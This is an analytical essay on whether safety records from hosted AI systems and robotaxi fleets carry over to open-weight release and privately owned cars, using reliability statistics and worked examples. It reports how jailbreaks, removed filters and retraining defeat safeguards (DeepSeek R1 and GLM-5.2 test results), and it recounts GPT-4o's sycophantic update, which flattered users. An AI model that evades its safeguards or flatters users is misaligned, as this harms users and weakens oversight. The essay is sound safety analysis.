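# Does safety evidence from centrally operated AI transfer to distributed release?

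## What changes when the provider stops running the system

The companies that build AI systems often run them too. A chatbot's developer usually keeps the model on servers it controls and answers every request from there. A robotaxi company owns its cars and decides which roads they may use. Running a system produces a record of incidents, failure rates, test results and reports of misuse, which becomes *safety evidence* when somebody uses it to argue that the system is safe enough. That argument is harder to make when others are about to take over running the system, because the company gathered its evidence while it controlled the users, safeguards, updates and logs. The evidence may not reliably predict what happens once thousands of other people run the same system in their own ways.

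Self-driving cars are one of the two main cases. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has so far run its cars as a taxi fleet. In April 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement with Toyota to explore, among other things, using its technology in personally owned vehicles. In the same announcement, Waymo (2025) reported that its cars had 81% fewer injury-causing crashes than a human benchmark. That figure comes from tens of millions of miles in cars that Waymo ran itself, but someone buying a Toyota with Waymo's technology would naturally take it to describe the car. In a March 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said he expected the technology to reach personal cars "eventually" but declined to give a date.

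A laboratory that has hosted a language model may decide to publish its *weights*, the numbers that define a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. In August 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the weights of two models, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI introduced them as new models, so they had no record of hosted use, although it had trained them with methods similar to those behind o3, a model it did host. A laboratory that published a model after hosting it for a year would have far more evidence from hosted use, and would also be more tempted to rely on it.

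### Terms

In a *centrally operated deployment*, one provider runs the system for all its users and can watch, restrict, update or stop it. In a *distributed release*, the system passes to many parties who run it themselves. Independent hosts may put the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Private owners may buy a machine, such as a car, with the system inside. Or the developer may publish *open weights*, which anyone can download, so independent hosts usually offer the model too. People often call such models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most come without the training data or the training code.

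The *operator* is whoever runs the system in practice. The company that builds the system is also its operator under central operation, but generally not after a distributed release. Evidence *transfers* when a rate or finding from one setting correctly predicts, or at least bounds, the same quantity in another. A bound is often enough. For example, a city deciding whether to admit privately owned self-driving cars wouldn't need their exact crash rate if it had good grounds for thinking the rate would stay below some level.

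### What the provider contributes to its own good record

A low incident count under central operation reflects both the model and a good deal of work by the provider to oversee its use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the host of a language model can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.

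A host can check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break its rules, so its misuse count comes from users it continually screens. The host also adds *provider-side safeguards*, such as filters on requests and answers, account checks and usage monitoring. These are separate from the model and are not included in the weights. A developer may publish a filter alongside the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who holds the weights. *Built-in safeguards*, such as a trained habit of refusing harmful requests, are included in the weights, though further training can weaken them. OpenAI told companies adopting gpt-oss that in some contexts they would have to add their own safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models.

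A robotaxi company can also avoid conditions that its cars handle badly. Dolgov says Waymo plans around an operating domain, defined by conditions such as freeways, snow, fog and traffic density, and a city qualifies if its conditions fall inside that domain. Waymo's first fully autonomous commercial service, in 2020, covered mostly Chandler, Arizona, which Dolgov considers relatively easy. Cold winters are among the hardest conditions to add because the car needs heating elements and cleaning equipment as well as better software. A fleet owner can wait until that hardware is ready, but a private owner in Minneapolis will want to use the car in January, and will do so unless the maker has built in a restriction.

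Maintenance, which is easier to overlook, also becomes the job of whoever runs the system. Waymo's cars return to a depot when they run low on charge or a rider leaves a mess, and staff there charge and clean them. Language models need less visible upkeep. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a particular chat format, and whoever runs the model must reproduce that format to get the best performance, for example by deleting the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. OpenAI handles such details for the models it hosts, but each host of gpt-oss has to get them right itself.

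Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. Some of them belong to a response team that deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. Waymo stresses that the agents neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. They answer questions sent by the cars, and the driving system may reject their advice. That distinction is important, but the crash rate still comes from cars that had agents available to help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which wrote to seven self-driving companies in 2026, found that such companies still rely on remote workers in difficult driving situations. A privately owned car would presumably need remote assistance too, and its safety would depend partly on the quality of that service.

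An episode in the spring of 2026 involved several of the remaining controls. Waymo's cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 reported incidents, all in April and May in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused its freeway routes in May but kept the cars running on surface streets, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In June it filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The recall affected up to 3,871 vehicles, and the freeway restriction remained in force while Waymo developed a software fix (NHTSA, 2026).

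Ownership made this response much simpler. Because Waymo owned all the cars, it knew which software each one ran and what each could do without a driver, and it used that information to work out which vehicles the recall covered, as it explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* adds that Waymo need not worry about owners who fail to install the update. While the fleet stays off freeways, its mileage is evidence about a service without freeways and should not count towards the expected crash rate of a private car that goes wherever its owner wants.

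### Three questions about any such record

The safety record of a centrally operated AI belongs to the model together with its filters, staff, maintenance and updates. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card instead of a system card because other parties would build the systems around the model and decide how to keep them safe. Operators can also train the model further, merge it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or build it into software that acts on its own. Toh and Jain conclude that an evaluation of the original does not transfer to these derivatives. This seems right for tests of the unaltered model, at least where nobody has checked how much the alteration matters. But it is too sweeping as a claim about all testing, because a developer can alter its own model before release, much as an attacker would, and measure the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b,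 and such a test can at least aim to estimate an upper limit on what others will achieve.

A system's *operational profile* is the mix of situations or requests it meets and the share of each. If that profile shifts, even an unaltered system will fail at a different rate. Asked about remote places, Dolgov suggested that a personally owned car might make sense where trips are too sparse to keep a taxi on standby. If he is right, private cars will be most useful in the places where the fleet has driven least. The spread is wider still with open weights, since Tse and colleagues expect the same model to be used in healthcare, finance and unregulated personal projects. People whom a host has banned can also download the model. The shift could also be for the better. A model that a hospital runs on its own machines for one narrow task may well get fewer strange requests than a public chatbot does.

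A recorded failure rate includes only the failures that somebody noticed, so it depends on the *detection rate*, the share of real harms that are recorded where someone can count them. If a provider catches nearly every failure and the operators who take over from it catch half, the recorded rate will fall by about half even though the system is no safer. Tse and colleagues warn that developers who publish weights can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a misuse to its source. They also note that open weights let outside researchers audit a model for bugs and biases, and check whether it behaves as the developer claims. Publishing the weights therefore probably makes some flaws in the model easier to find but harm from private use harder to detect.

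### Why the answer matters before release

Within a single year, OpenAI has both run a system itself and released one for others to run. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early usage and user feedback, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

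OpenAI's offline evaluations before launch found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the favourable results. Only live use exposed the fault. Casper and colleagues credit external evaluation with the discovery, while OpenAI's account mentions user feedback and internal signals. Central control contributed to the harm by putting the faulty version in front of ChatGPT's users within two days, but it also let OpenAI withdraw that version about five days after the rollout began.

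No such remedy exists for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI wrote in the model card that determined attackers could retrain the model to get past its refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues, who draw the contrast with GPT-4o, put the model's downloads at over 3 million a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A site can make a model harder to get by no longer offering it, but nobody can reliably stop people from using existing copies. A corrected version helps only if the people running those copies install it. Tse and colleagues describe open release as irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later.

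A year's incident count for ChatGPT would include only about five days of the sycophantic update, because OpenAI withdrew it. Had OpenAI released the same version as open weights, some operators might have kept running it for years. The hosted count therefore reflects a model whose provider keeps repairing its worst faults. A developer that relies on such a count when publishing weights is assuming either that no such faults remain or that outside operators will repair them. It has to test that assumption before releasing the weights.

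### A range with two ends

Few systems are entirely centrally operated or entirely distributed. Many companies use a hosted model through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the provider's machines. These companies already have some control. When instructions conflict, OpenAI trains its models to follow the system message first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, so a firm that builds an application can override its customers' instructions. With gpt-oss, the operator can also write the system message. Some providers also let customers train a hosted model further, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safety training this way. The provider could in principle have detected the attempt and cut off access.

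Toh and Jain summarise an earlier scheme by the researcher Solaiman, which orders release options from least to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights and fully open. Because API access lets other firms instruct the model, a model that has spent a year behind an API has produced some evidence about use under their instructions. The quality of that evidence depends on what the provider could see, and Tse and colleagues think that API providers have only a narrow view of what their customers do with a model.

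The maker of a privately owned self-driving car could keep varying degrees of control over it. It would keep most of a fleet owner's control if it retained remote updates, driving logs and the power to close certain roads to the car, but very little if it handed over all of these. Waymo and Toyota did not specify in their announcement how control would be divided.

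## When past reliability predicts future reliability: the statistical theory

Long before anyone hosted a language model, engineers used past operation as part of the evidence for judging software that shuts down reactors or flies aircraft. Their theory starts from the operational profile, an idea that goes back to the software engineer John Musa. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) recounts that Musa described a program's use as a set of "run types", each with a probability.

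*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a pet-photograph classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both figures are correct for the photographs tested. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so a customer who photographs German pets at random should expect an accuracy of about 90.7%.

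### The failure rate as a weighted sum

Suppose a system handles N requests, and a share w_s of them belongs to situation s. That makes N × w_s requests of this kind. If a fraction r_s of them fail, they produce N × w_s × r_s failures. Adding up the failures from all situations and dividing by N gives the overall failure rate:

R = Σ w_s r_s

The shares w_s describe how people use the system, and the rates r_s describe how it performs in each situation. A provider that publishes only R has merged the two, and nobody can separate them later unless the provider logged the situation for each request.

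Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply the same sum to language models. They estimate reliability separately for each kind of task, such as coding in Python, and weight the results by how much of each kind a given user does. Their method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it does not fit an agent that works through a long chain of steps or a chat that remembers earlier chats. In those cases, an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

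### Reweighting an old record

If the use changes and the system does not, the old record can still give the new failure rate. Write v_s for the new shares, and the new rate is

R_new = Σ v_s r_s

Either of Wiesbrock's testers could have calculated 90.7% this way without taking another photograph. The calculation is correct if each r_s is the same as before, every situation in the new profile also occurred in the old one, and someone knows the new shares.

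The new shares are difficult to know before a release. A developer can look at similar products and do market research, but *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) considers it difficult, if not impossible, to know the exact profile until the software reaches the market. Under central operation the problem shrinks with time because the provider can count the inputs it receives. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a central profile that draws on every running copy of a program. After a distributed release, those counts are available to the separate operators, who may not keep or share them. Studies of who uses hosted and downloaded models can measure part of the shift. Even a complete archive of past conversations would not be enough, however. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial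 Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that conversation history alone cannot identify the process that produces the next inputs, so anyone who treats old conversations as a sample of future ones has to justify this.

Whether the r_s stay the same depends partly on how narrowly the situations are categorized. "Driving in rain" has a single failure rate only if rain in Seattle is much like rain in Phoenix. Narrower categories make a constant rate more believable, but they leave fewer observations in each category and more categories with none. Wiesbrock proposes dividing the categories until one can reasonably assume that the system behaves uniformly within each. Deciding when that assumption is reasonable requires a judgement about the system that no formula provides.

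When the new profile includes situations that the old record never covered, reweighting gives a range. Let u be the share of new use that falls in such situations. The failure rate there could be anything from 0 to 1, so

Σ v_s r_s ≤ R_new ≤ Σ v_s r_s + u

where the sum covers only the situations already seen. The range widens quickly. If one request in a thousand is of an unseen kind, the upper end rises by 1,000 failures per million, which would swamp most rates that a provider would care to publish. Only evidence from outside the record can narrow it, such as a separate test or a physical limit on what the system can do. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the conditions of a deployment as part of the safety claim itself, so that extending the claim to new conditions takes additional evidence.

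### A worked example

The invented figures below are for a provider that hosts a chatbot and sorts its requests into ordinary, sensitive and hostile ones. When the provider publishes the model's weights, each type's share of requests changes but its harm rate stays the same.

| Requests | Harm rate | Share when hosted | Harms per million requests | Share after release | Harms per million requests |
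|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.9% | 0.99 | 95% | 0.95 |
| Sensitive | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 | 4% | 4 |
| Hostile | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| All | | 100% | about 12 | 100% | about 105 |

The harm rate rises almost ninefold although the model answers every kind of request exactly as before. Hostile requests account for most of the harm in both columns, so the forecast depends mainly on two small numbers, the hostile share and the hostile harm rate. The provider knows neither very well. After a million hosted requests it would have seen about ten harms from hostile use, and with so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly half to nearly twice the observed one. The figure of 105 could therefore be anything from about 50 to 190, even if the new shares are exactly right.

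A provider that logged only its total of 12 harms could still calculate an upper limit on the new rate. No type of request has grown more than tenfold, so the new rate is at most ten times the old one, or 120 per million. Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo, who study the reliability of safety-critical software, have derived confidence bounds for the same general problem, in which the profile differs between testing and operation.

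Now suppose that operators also remove the safeguards, and that hostile requests then cause harm half the time. The total rises to about 5,005 harms per million, 5,000 of them from hostile requests, far above the ceiling of 120. Reweighting could not have predicted this, because the hosted record contains no hostile requests to a model without safeguards. In this example, the change of users multiplies harm by about 9, and the loss of safeguards multiplies it by a further 48. In a real case the change of users could have the larger effect, and a provider needs separate evidence about each.

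### What a clean record proves

Many arguments for safety rest on a record with no serious failures. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Values of p that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with the clean record. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n when n is large, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

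*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If fatalities did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, and an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 20% over human drivers would require about 11 billion. Injuries are more common, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the rate of reported injuries was no higher than for human drivers. Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016, and the larger totals are no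 longer unrealistic for crashes and injuries, but the calculation still explains why evidence about deaths lags so far behind.

Both calculations assume that every trial comes from the same source. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a constant rate, like the one Kalra and Paddock use, suits an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. More miles make the estimate for those conditions more precise but give no information about other conditions.

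The invented chatbot causes 12 harms per million hosted requests, so the provider has about a 30% chance of seeing no harm in its first 100,000. If that happens, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 per million, which is correct for the hosted service but too low after release, when the rate is 105. If the provider knows that no type of request will become more than ten times as common, it can multiply the bound by ten and claim at most 300 per million, which covers the rate of 105. But once operators remove the safeguards, the rate is 5,005 and the claim fails. A hosted record a hundred times as long would narrow the error bars, but the claim would still fail.

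### Where the two settings differ

Researchers in medicine and demography have long used reweighting to study whether a result from one population holds in another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) begins with a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the average effect in New York is the sum of the Los Angeles effects, each multiplied by the share of New Yorkers in that age group. This is the formula for R_new with age groups in place of situations.

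Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the trial recorded people's language skills instead of their ages. Language skill has no effect on the treatment and is only a rough sign of age. If New Yorkers are just as old as Angelenos but learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by language skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers really are older, the result needs some adjustment. The figures on language skill look the same in both cases, so they conclude that transportability, their word for when a result may carry over, is "a causal, not statistical notion".

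Hosts of language models rely on rough signs of this sort all the time, because they can see what a user typed but have to guess the purpose. Suppose questions about picking locks become four times as common after a release, either because a locksmiths' college adopted the model or because burglars did. Harm would increase more in the second case, even though the share of lock-picking questions changed by the same amount.

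To keep track of such differences, Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, and they add a special node wherever the two populations may differ. A small diagram for the release of a model has one arrow from the type of request to harm and another from the safeguards to harm. The special node represents the change of operator. If the new operators differ only in their customers, the node has a single arrow, pointing to the type of request, and reweighting is valid. If they can also switch off the filters, the node needs a second arrow, pointing to the safeguards, and the hosted harm rates no longer carry over, even for requests of the same type. If they retrain the model, the node needs another arrow. If every part of the diagram might differ, no evidence carries over from one setting to the other.

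The diagram also shows what extra evidence would help. If the provider measures the harm rate for each type of request with and without safeguards, those rates can carry over to distributed release. The provider then needs the share of requests in each combination of request type and safeguard status. In the invented example, if a quarter of hostile requests went to copies without safeguards, the total would be about 1,330 harms per million. But people with hostile aims will look for those copies, so even if only a quarter of copies lack safeguards, they could receive far more than a quarter of hostile requests, and the total could be much closer to 5,005.

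### Partial credit for past operation

Developers usually have reasons for confidence beyond the operating record, such as simulations or a simple backup system that brings a car to a safe stop. Bayesian statistics can combine these reasons with the record. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which describes how probable each possible failure rate seemed beforehand, and updates it using the record. When the record contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which hardly anyone can justify.

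Conservative Bayesian inference is a way around this. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing it for assessing safety-critical systems. The assessor states only a limited belief that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain level. Infinitely many priors agree with that belief, so the assessor finds the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion and reports that conclusion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an early application, in which Strigini and Povyakalo found the smallest probability that a system that had survived all its previous uses would survive a certain number of further ones.

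Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. They supposed that a company aims to make its car a hundred times safer than a human driver and is 90% confident, before any road testing, that it has succeeded. The company would then need 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, compared with 275 million in the original calculation. If its initial confidence were only 10%, it would need 476 million. The reduction to 69 million is therefore justified only if the engineering evidence supports the 90% confidence.

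Zhao and colleagues next consider a question closely related to distributed release. A car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a fatality, and the company wants to make the same safety claim about City B. If the company is certain that City B is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, well over twice what City A required. Zhao and colleagues attribute this apparent paradox to the different assumptions about the two cities. The company had strong grounds for believing that it had met its safety goal in City A, but for City B it has only the weaker belief that B is probably no more dangerous than A.

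A very long clean record in City A can even lower confidence that the car will be safe in City B. The record makes it harder to believe that the car is mediocre everywhere, so the worst-case prior puts more weight on the remaining possibility, that City A is exceptionally easy and City B is not. This result follows from a deliberately pessimistic prior and perhaps shouldn't alarm anyone in practice. Still, it resembles a reasonable suspicion about a hosted service, that a spotless record may reflect how well the provider looks after the system.

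Assessors tend to either accept an old record in full or discard it, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026). Their numerical example gives the record partial credit. A self-driving car has driven through autumn and winter without a failure and will now operate in spring and summer in the same city. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which they take as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free scenarios in winter then count as about 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the remaining doubt is about how the seasons compare.

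An exchange rate of about eight to one is useful, but it comes from a favourable case in which the car is the same and the new conditions are probably easier. Robotaxi companies choose their fleets' operating conditions, so they often have to extrapolate from easier driving to harder. A developer about to publish a model's weights would struggle to justify even 80% confidence that use outside its control will be no worse, but a hospital that plans to run the model for one narrow task might have good grounds for that confidence.

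The quality of the old record also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene in its own plan. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, and some logs record that it failed without recording how. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A hosted model's count of "incidents" has the same weakness if it combines wrongful refusals with harmful answers.

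Evidence can also be built up in stages, which limits the damage if it turns out to be wrong. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that when a new type of aircraft enters service, there have been too few test flights to predict safe operation over its whole lifetime. Regulators need only enough confidence for the first six months or so with a small number of aircraft. Those months then supply evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues have given this practice, which they call confidence bootstrapping, a conservative Bayesian basis. It works only if someone can hold back the next stage. A developer that publishes weights cannot limit the number of copies in the way a manufacturer of private cars can by selling them in small batches.

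### Proven in use, and the loss of Ariane 5

Industrial safety standards have rules for reusing components with a good history. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, lets a component count as "proven in use" if it has a clearly limited function and documents show that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and the supplier must analyse any differences. The standard's guidance on statistical testing also states its assumptions: test cases must follow the same distribution as real demands, runs must be independent, and there must be an adequate way to notice any failure. The last assumption concerns the detection rate, which usually falls when many parties operate a system instead of one.

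ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, requires about 1.2 billion hours of service without a safety-relevant incident for components in its most demanding safety class. That record supports, with 70% confidence, a rate below one incident per billion hours. The calculation uses the same formula as the rule of three, which assumes 95% confidence. The manufacturer must also monitor the component in the field and assess the effect of any change to it or to its conditions of use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao criticise such rules because they do not specify how much weight an old record deserves when the new case does not fully match the old one.

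A self-driving system could in principle meet these conditions if it moved from a fleet to private cars with the same hardware, the same software and similar roads. A general-purpose language model does not meet them, because its function is not clearly limited. If its weights are published, operators may also alter them, and the component in use would then no longer be the one with the good history.

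The standard cautionary example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. The rocket reused the inertial reference system, which measures position and motion, from its predecessor, Ariane 4, where the software had worked well. The part of the software that aligned the system before launch kept running briefly after lift-off. This had been convenient on earlier Ariane rockets when the countdown was held late, but on Ariane 5 the alignment software served no purpose in flight.

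Ariane 5 took a different path after launch and gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number related to that speed grew too large for the 16-bit format the software was converting it to. The engineers had protected only some of the conversions against this error. They left this one unprotected because the value could never grow so large on Ariane 4. The unit shut down and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The rocket swerved sharply, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory.

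In terms of the formula, every Ariane 4 flight took place in situations where the fault could not appear. A thousand more flights would have lowered the rule-of-three bound for Ariane 4 without removing the fault. Ariane 5 also carried a backup unit, but it ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second before the primary unit. Similarly, when thousands of operators run a model from identical weights, the copies are not independent safeguards against a new kind of input, and one copy's clean record already provides much of the evidence that the others would.

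### People who look for the worst case

Some people who use a language model look for requests on which it fails, whereas the hazards in rocket launches and driving are not chosen to cause failures. An average over past requests is therefore the wrong quantity to predict. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues for this reason distinguish reliability, which can be studied in a benign environment, from security, which requires an account of who is attacking and what they can do.

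The invented chatbot fails on one hostile request in a hundred. That is a fairly strong defence against someone who can try only once, but someone who can make 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. A host may close the attacker's account after the first few attempts, but nobody can cut off access to a downloaded copy. The attempts also won't stay independent for long, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it and share it, and the harm rate for that wording may be close to one. In the weighted sum, the attacker is moving all the weight onto the situation with the largest r_s.

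For this purpose a developer needs to estimate the highest failure rate that a capable attacker could cause. A *tampering evaluation*, such as OpenAI's test of a deliberately altered gpt-oss-120b, is meant to provide that estimate. The result can carry over to a distributed release even if the new shares are unknown, because the evaluation does not average over users. But statistical theory offers little help in judging how good the estimate is. The rule of three applies to random trials, so 300 failed attempts by one team do not give a 95% bound on what a more skilful team would achieve.

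A worst-case figure also overstates the harm from ordinary use. A hospital that wants to know how often a model will garble a patient's notes needs the average over its own patients. Forecasting the total harm after a release requires both figures and an estimate of how many people will try to misuse the model. For private cars, the average is mostly the relevant figure, because hazards such as ice and fog occur regardless of the software's weaknesses. However, an owner who wants to defeat a restriction has far more time alone with the car than a taxi passenger does.

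## Experiments that remove the provider's safeguards or alter the model

Forecasting harm from the invented chatbot required two harm rates for each type of request, one with safeguards and one without. Researchers can measure something similar for real models by asking a model the same questions twice and changing one protection in between. That change explains any large difference in the answers. These experiments can show how much of a hosted model's good record depends on its host, but they cannot predict how much harm a release will cause, because they count unsafe answers instead of actual harms and testers write the questions.

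### One model with and without its host's filter

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offers its reasoning model R1 both as a hosted service and as open weights. The hosted service includes what DeepSeek calls a risk control system, which checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If a message matches, the system sends the conversation and eleven safety standards to another DeepSeek model, V3, which judges whether R1's answer meets the standards. The system uses that judgement to decide whether to retract the conversation. People who download R1 have to build this protection themselves if they want it, and DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service do so.

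*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the model with and without these controls. DeepSeek's testers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of unsafe content, such as ethnic discrimination and drug offences, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels on a sample matched human labels more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek then repeated the test with *jailbreaks*, instructions meant to get a model past its safety training. It took these from a collection of 2,232 templates and combined them with the questions at random.

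| Test | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, R1 with risk controls | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| Plain questions, R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| Jailbreaks, R1 with risk controls | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| Jailbreaks, R1 alone | 85.9% | 1.9% |

Without the risk controls, R1's rate of unsafe answers is three times as high for plain questions and 20 times as high for jailbreaks. No single correction factor can therefore convert the hosted model's rate into the downloaded model's. Removing the controls would multiply unsafe answers by about four if one in ten of these questions came with a jailbreak, and by about nine if half of them did.

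The hosted figures are also misleading about jailbreaks. Adding a jailbreak halves the hosted service's unsafe rate but more than triples the bare model's. The templates probably contain wording that makes a keyword match more likely, and DeepSeek instructs V3 to watch for manipulation. Jailbreaks defeat R1's built-in safeguards most of the time, but someone who saw only the hosted results might conclude that R1 resists them well.

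A good filter can also hide differences between models. DeepSeek ran the same tests on V3. With the risk controls on, jailbreaks produced unsafe answers 2.3% of the time for V3 and 4.3% for R1. With the controls off, the rates were 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1. On plain questions, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers than OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its controls were on, but more than any other model in the comparison when they were off. DeepSeek tested o1 and Claude with their providers' protections in place.

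These results may exaggerate how well the filter works on real users, since DeepSeek designed both the filter and the test around similar kinds of unsafe content. On plain questions, the filter reduced unsafe answers by about 17 percentage points but raised refusals by about 22 points, so the share of answers that were safe and addressed the question fell from 69% to 64%.

An answer counted as unsafe can also be fairly harmless. On six public safety benchmarks, R1 averaged 95.0 with the risk controls and 85.9 without them, but the whole difference came from one benchmark, HarmBench. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result there to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Printing song lyrics is a much milder failure than explaining how to make a weapon, but both lower the score.

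Comparisons between companies' products usually vary the model and the safeguards together. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini. But a safeguard rejected 44.8% of the test inputs, apparently before they reached o3-mini. The result is useful for comparing the products as people used them at the time, but it is a poor basis for predicting how o3-mini would behave if OpenAI published its weights, because nobody saw the model's answers to nearly half the inputs.

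### GLM-5.2 on an evaluator's own servers

An outside evaluator can test a model as an independent operator would run it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as open weights in June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, without adding filters. CAISI did not test Z.ai's API or any other company's, and it warned that results there might differ, especially for safeguards. The findings therefore describe GLM-5.2 as run by someone who leaves the weights unchanged and adds no safeguards.

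CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyber attacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks would have been of limited use to an attacker because they tended to make the model's responses less detailed.

By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a test in which a model uses software tools over many steps to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Ten tasks is a small sample, but if the model refused such tasks even half the time, the chance of seeing no refusals would be about one in a thousand. CAISI attributes the result to safeguards that do not fully prevent help with offensive work when nothing in the request is openly malicious. Security researchers make the same kind of request for legitimate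 reasons, so the model cannot easily distinguish them from attackers.

A refusal rate therefore applies only to the kinds of requests tested. A developer could correctly report that GLM-5.2 refuses most blunt requests in testing, while an operator who builds it into a coding agent gets no refusals.

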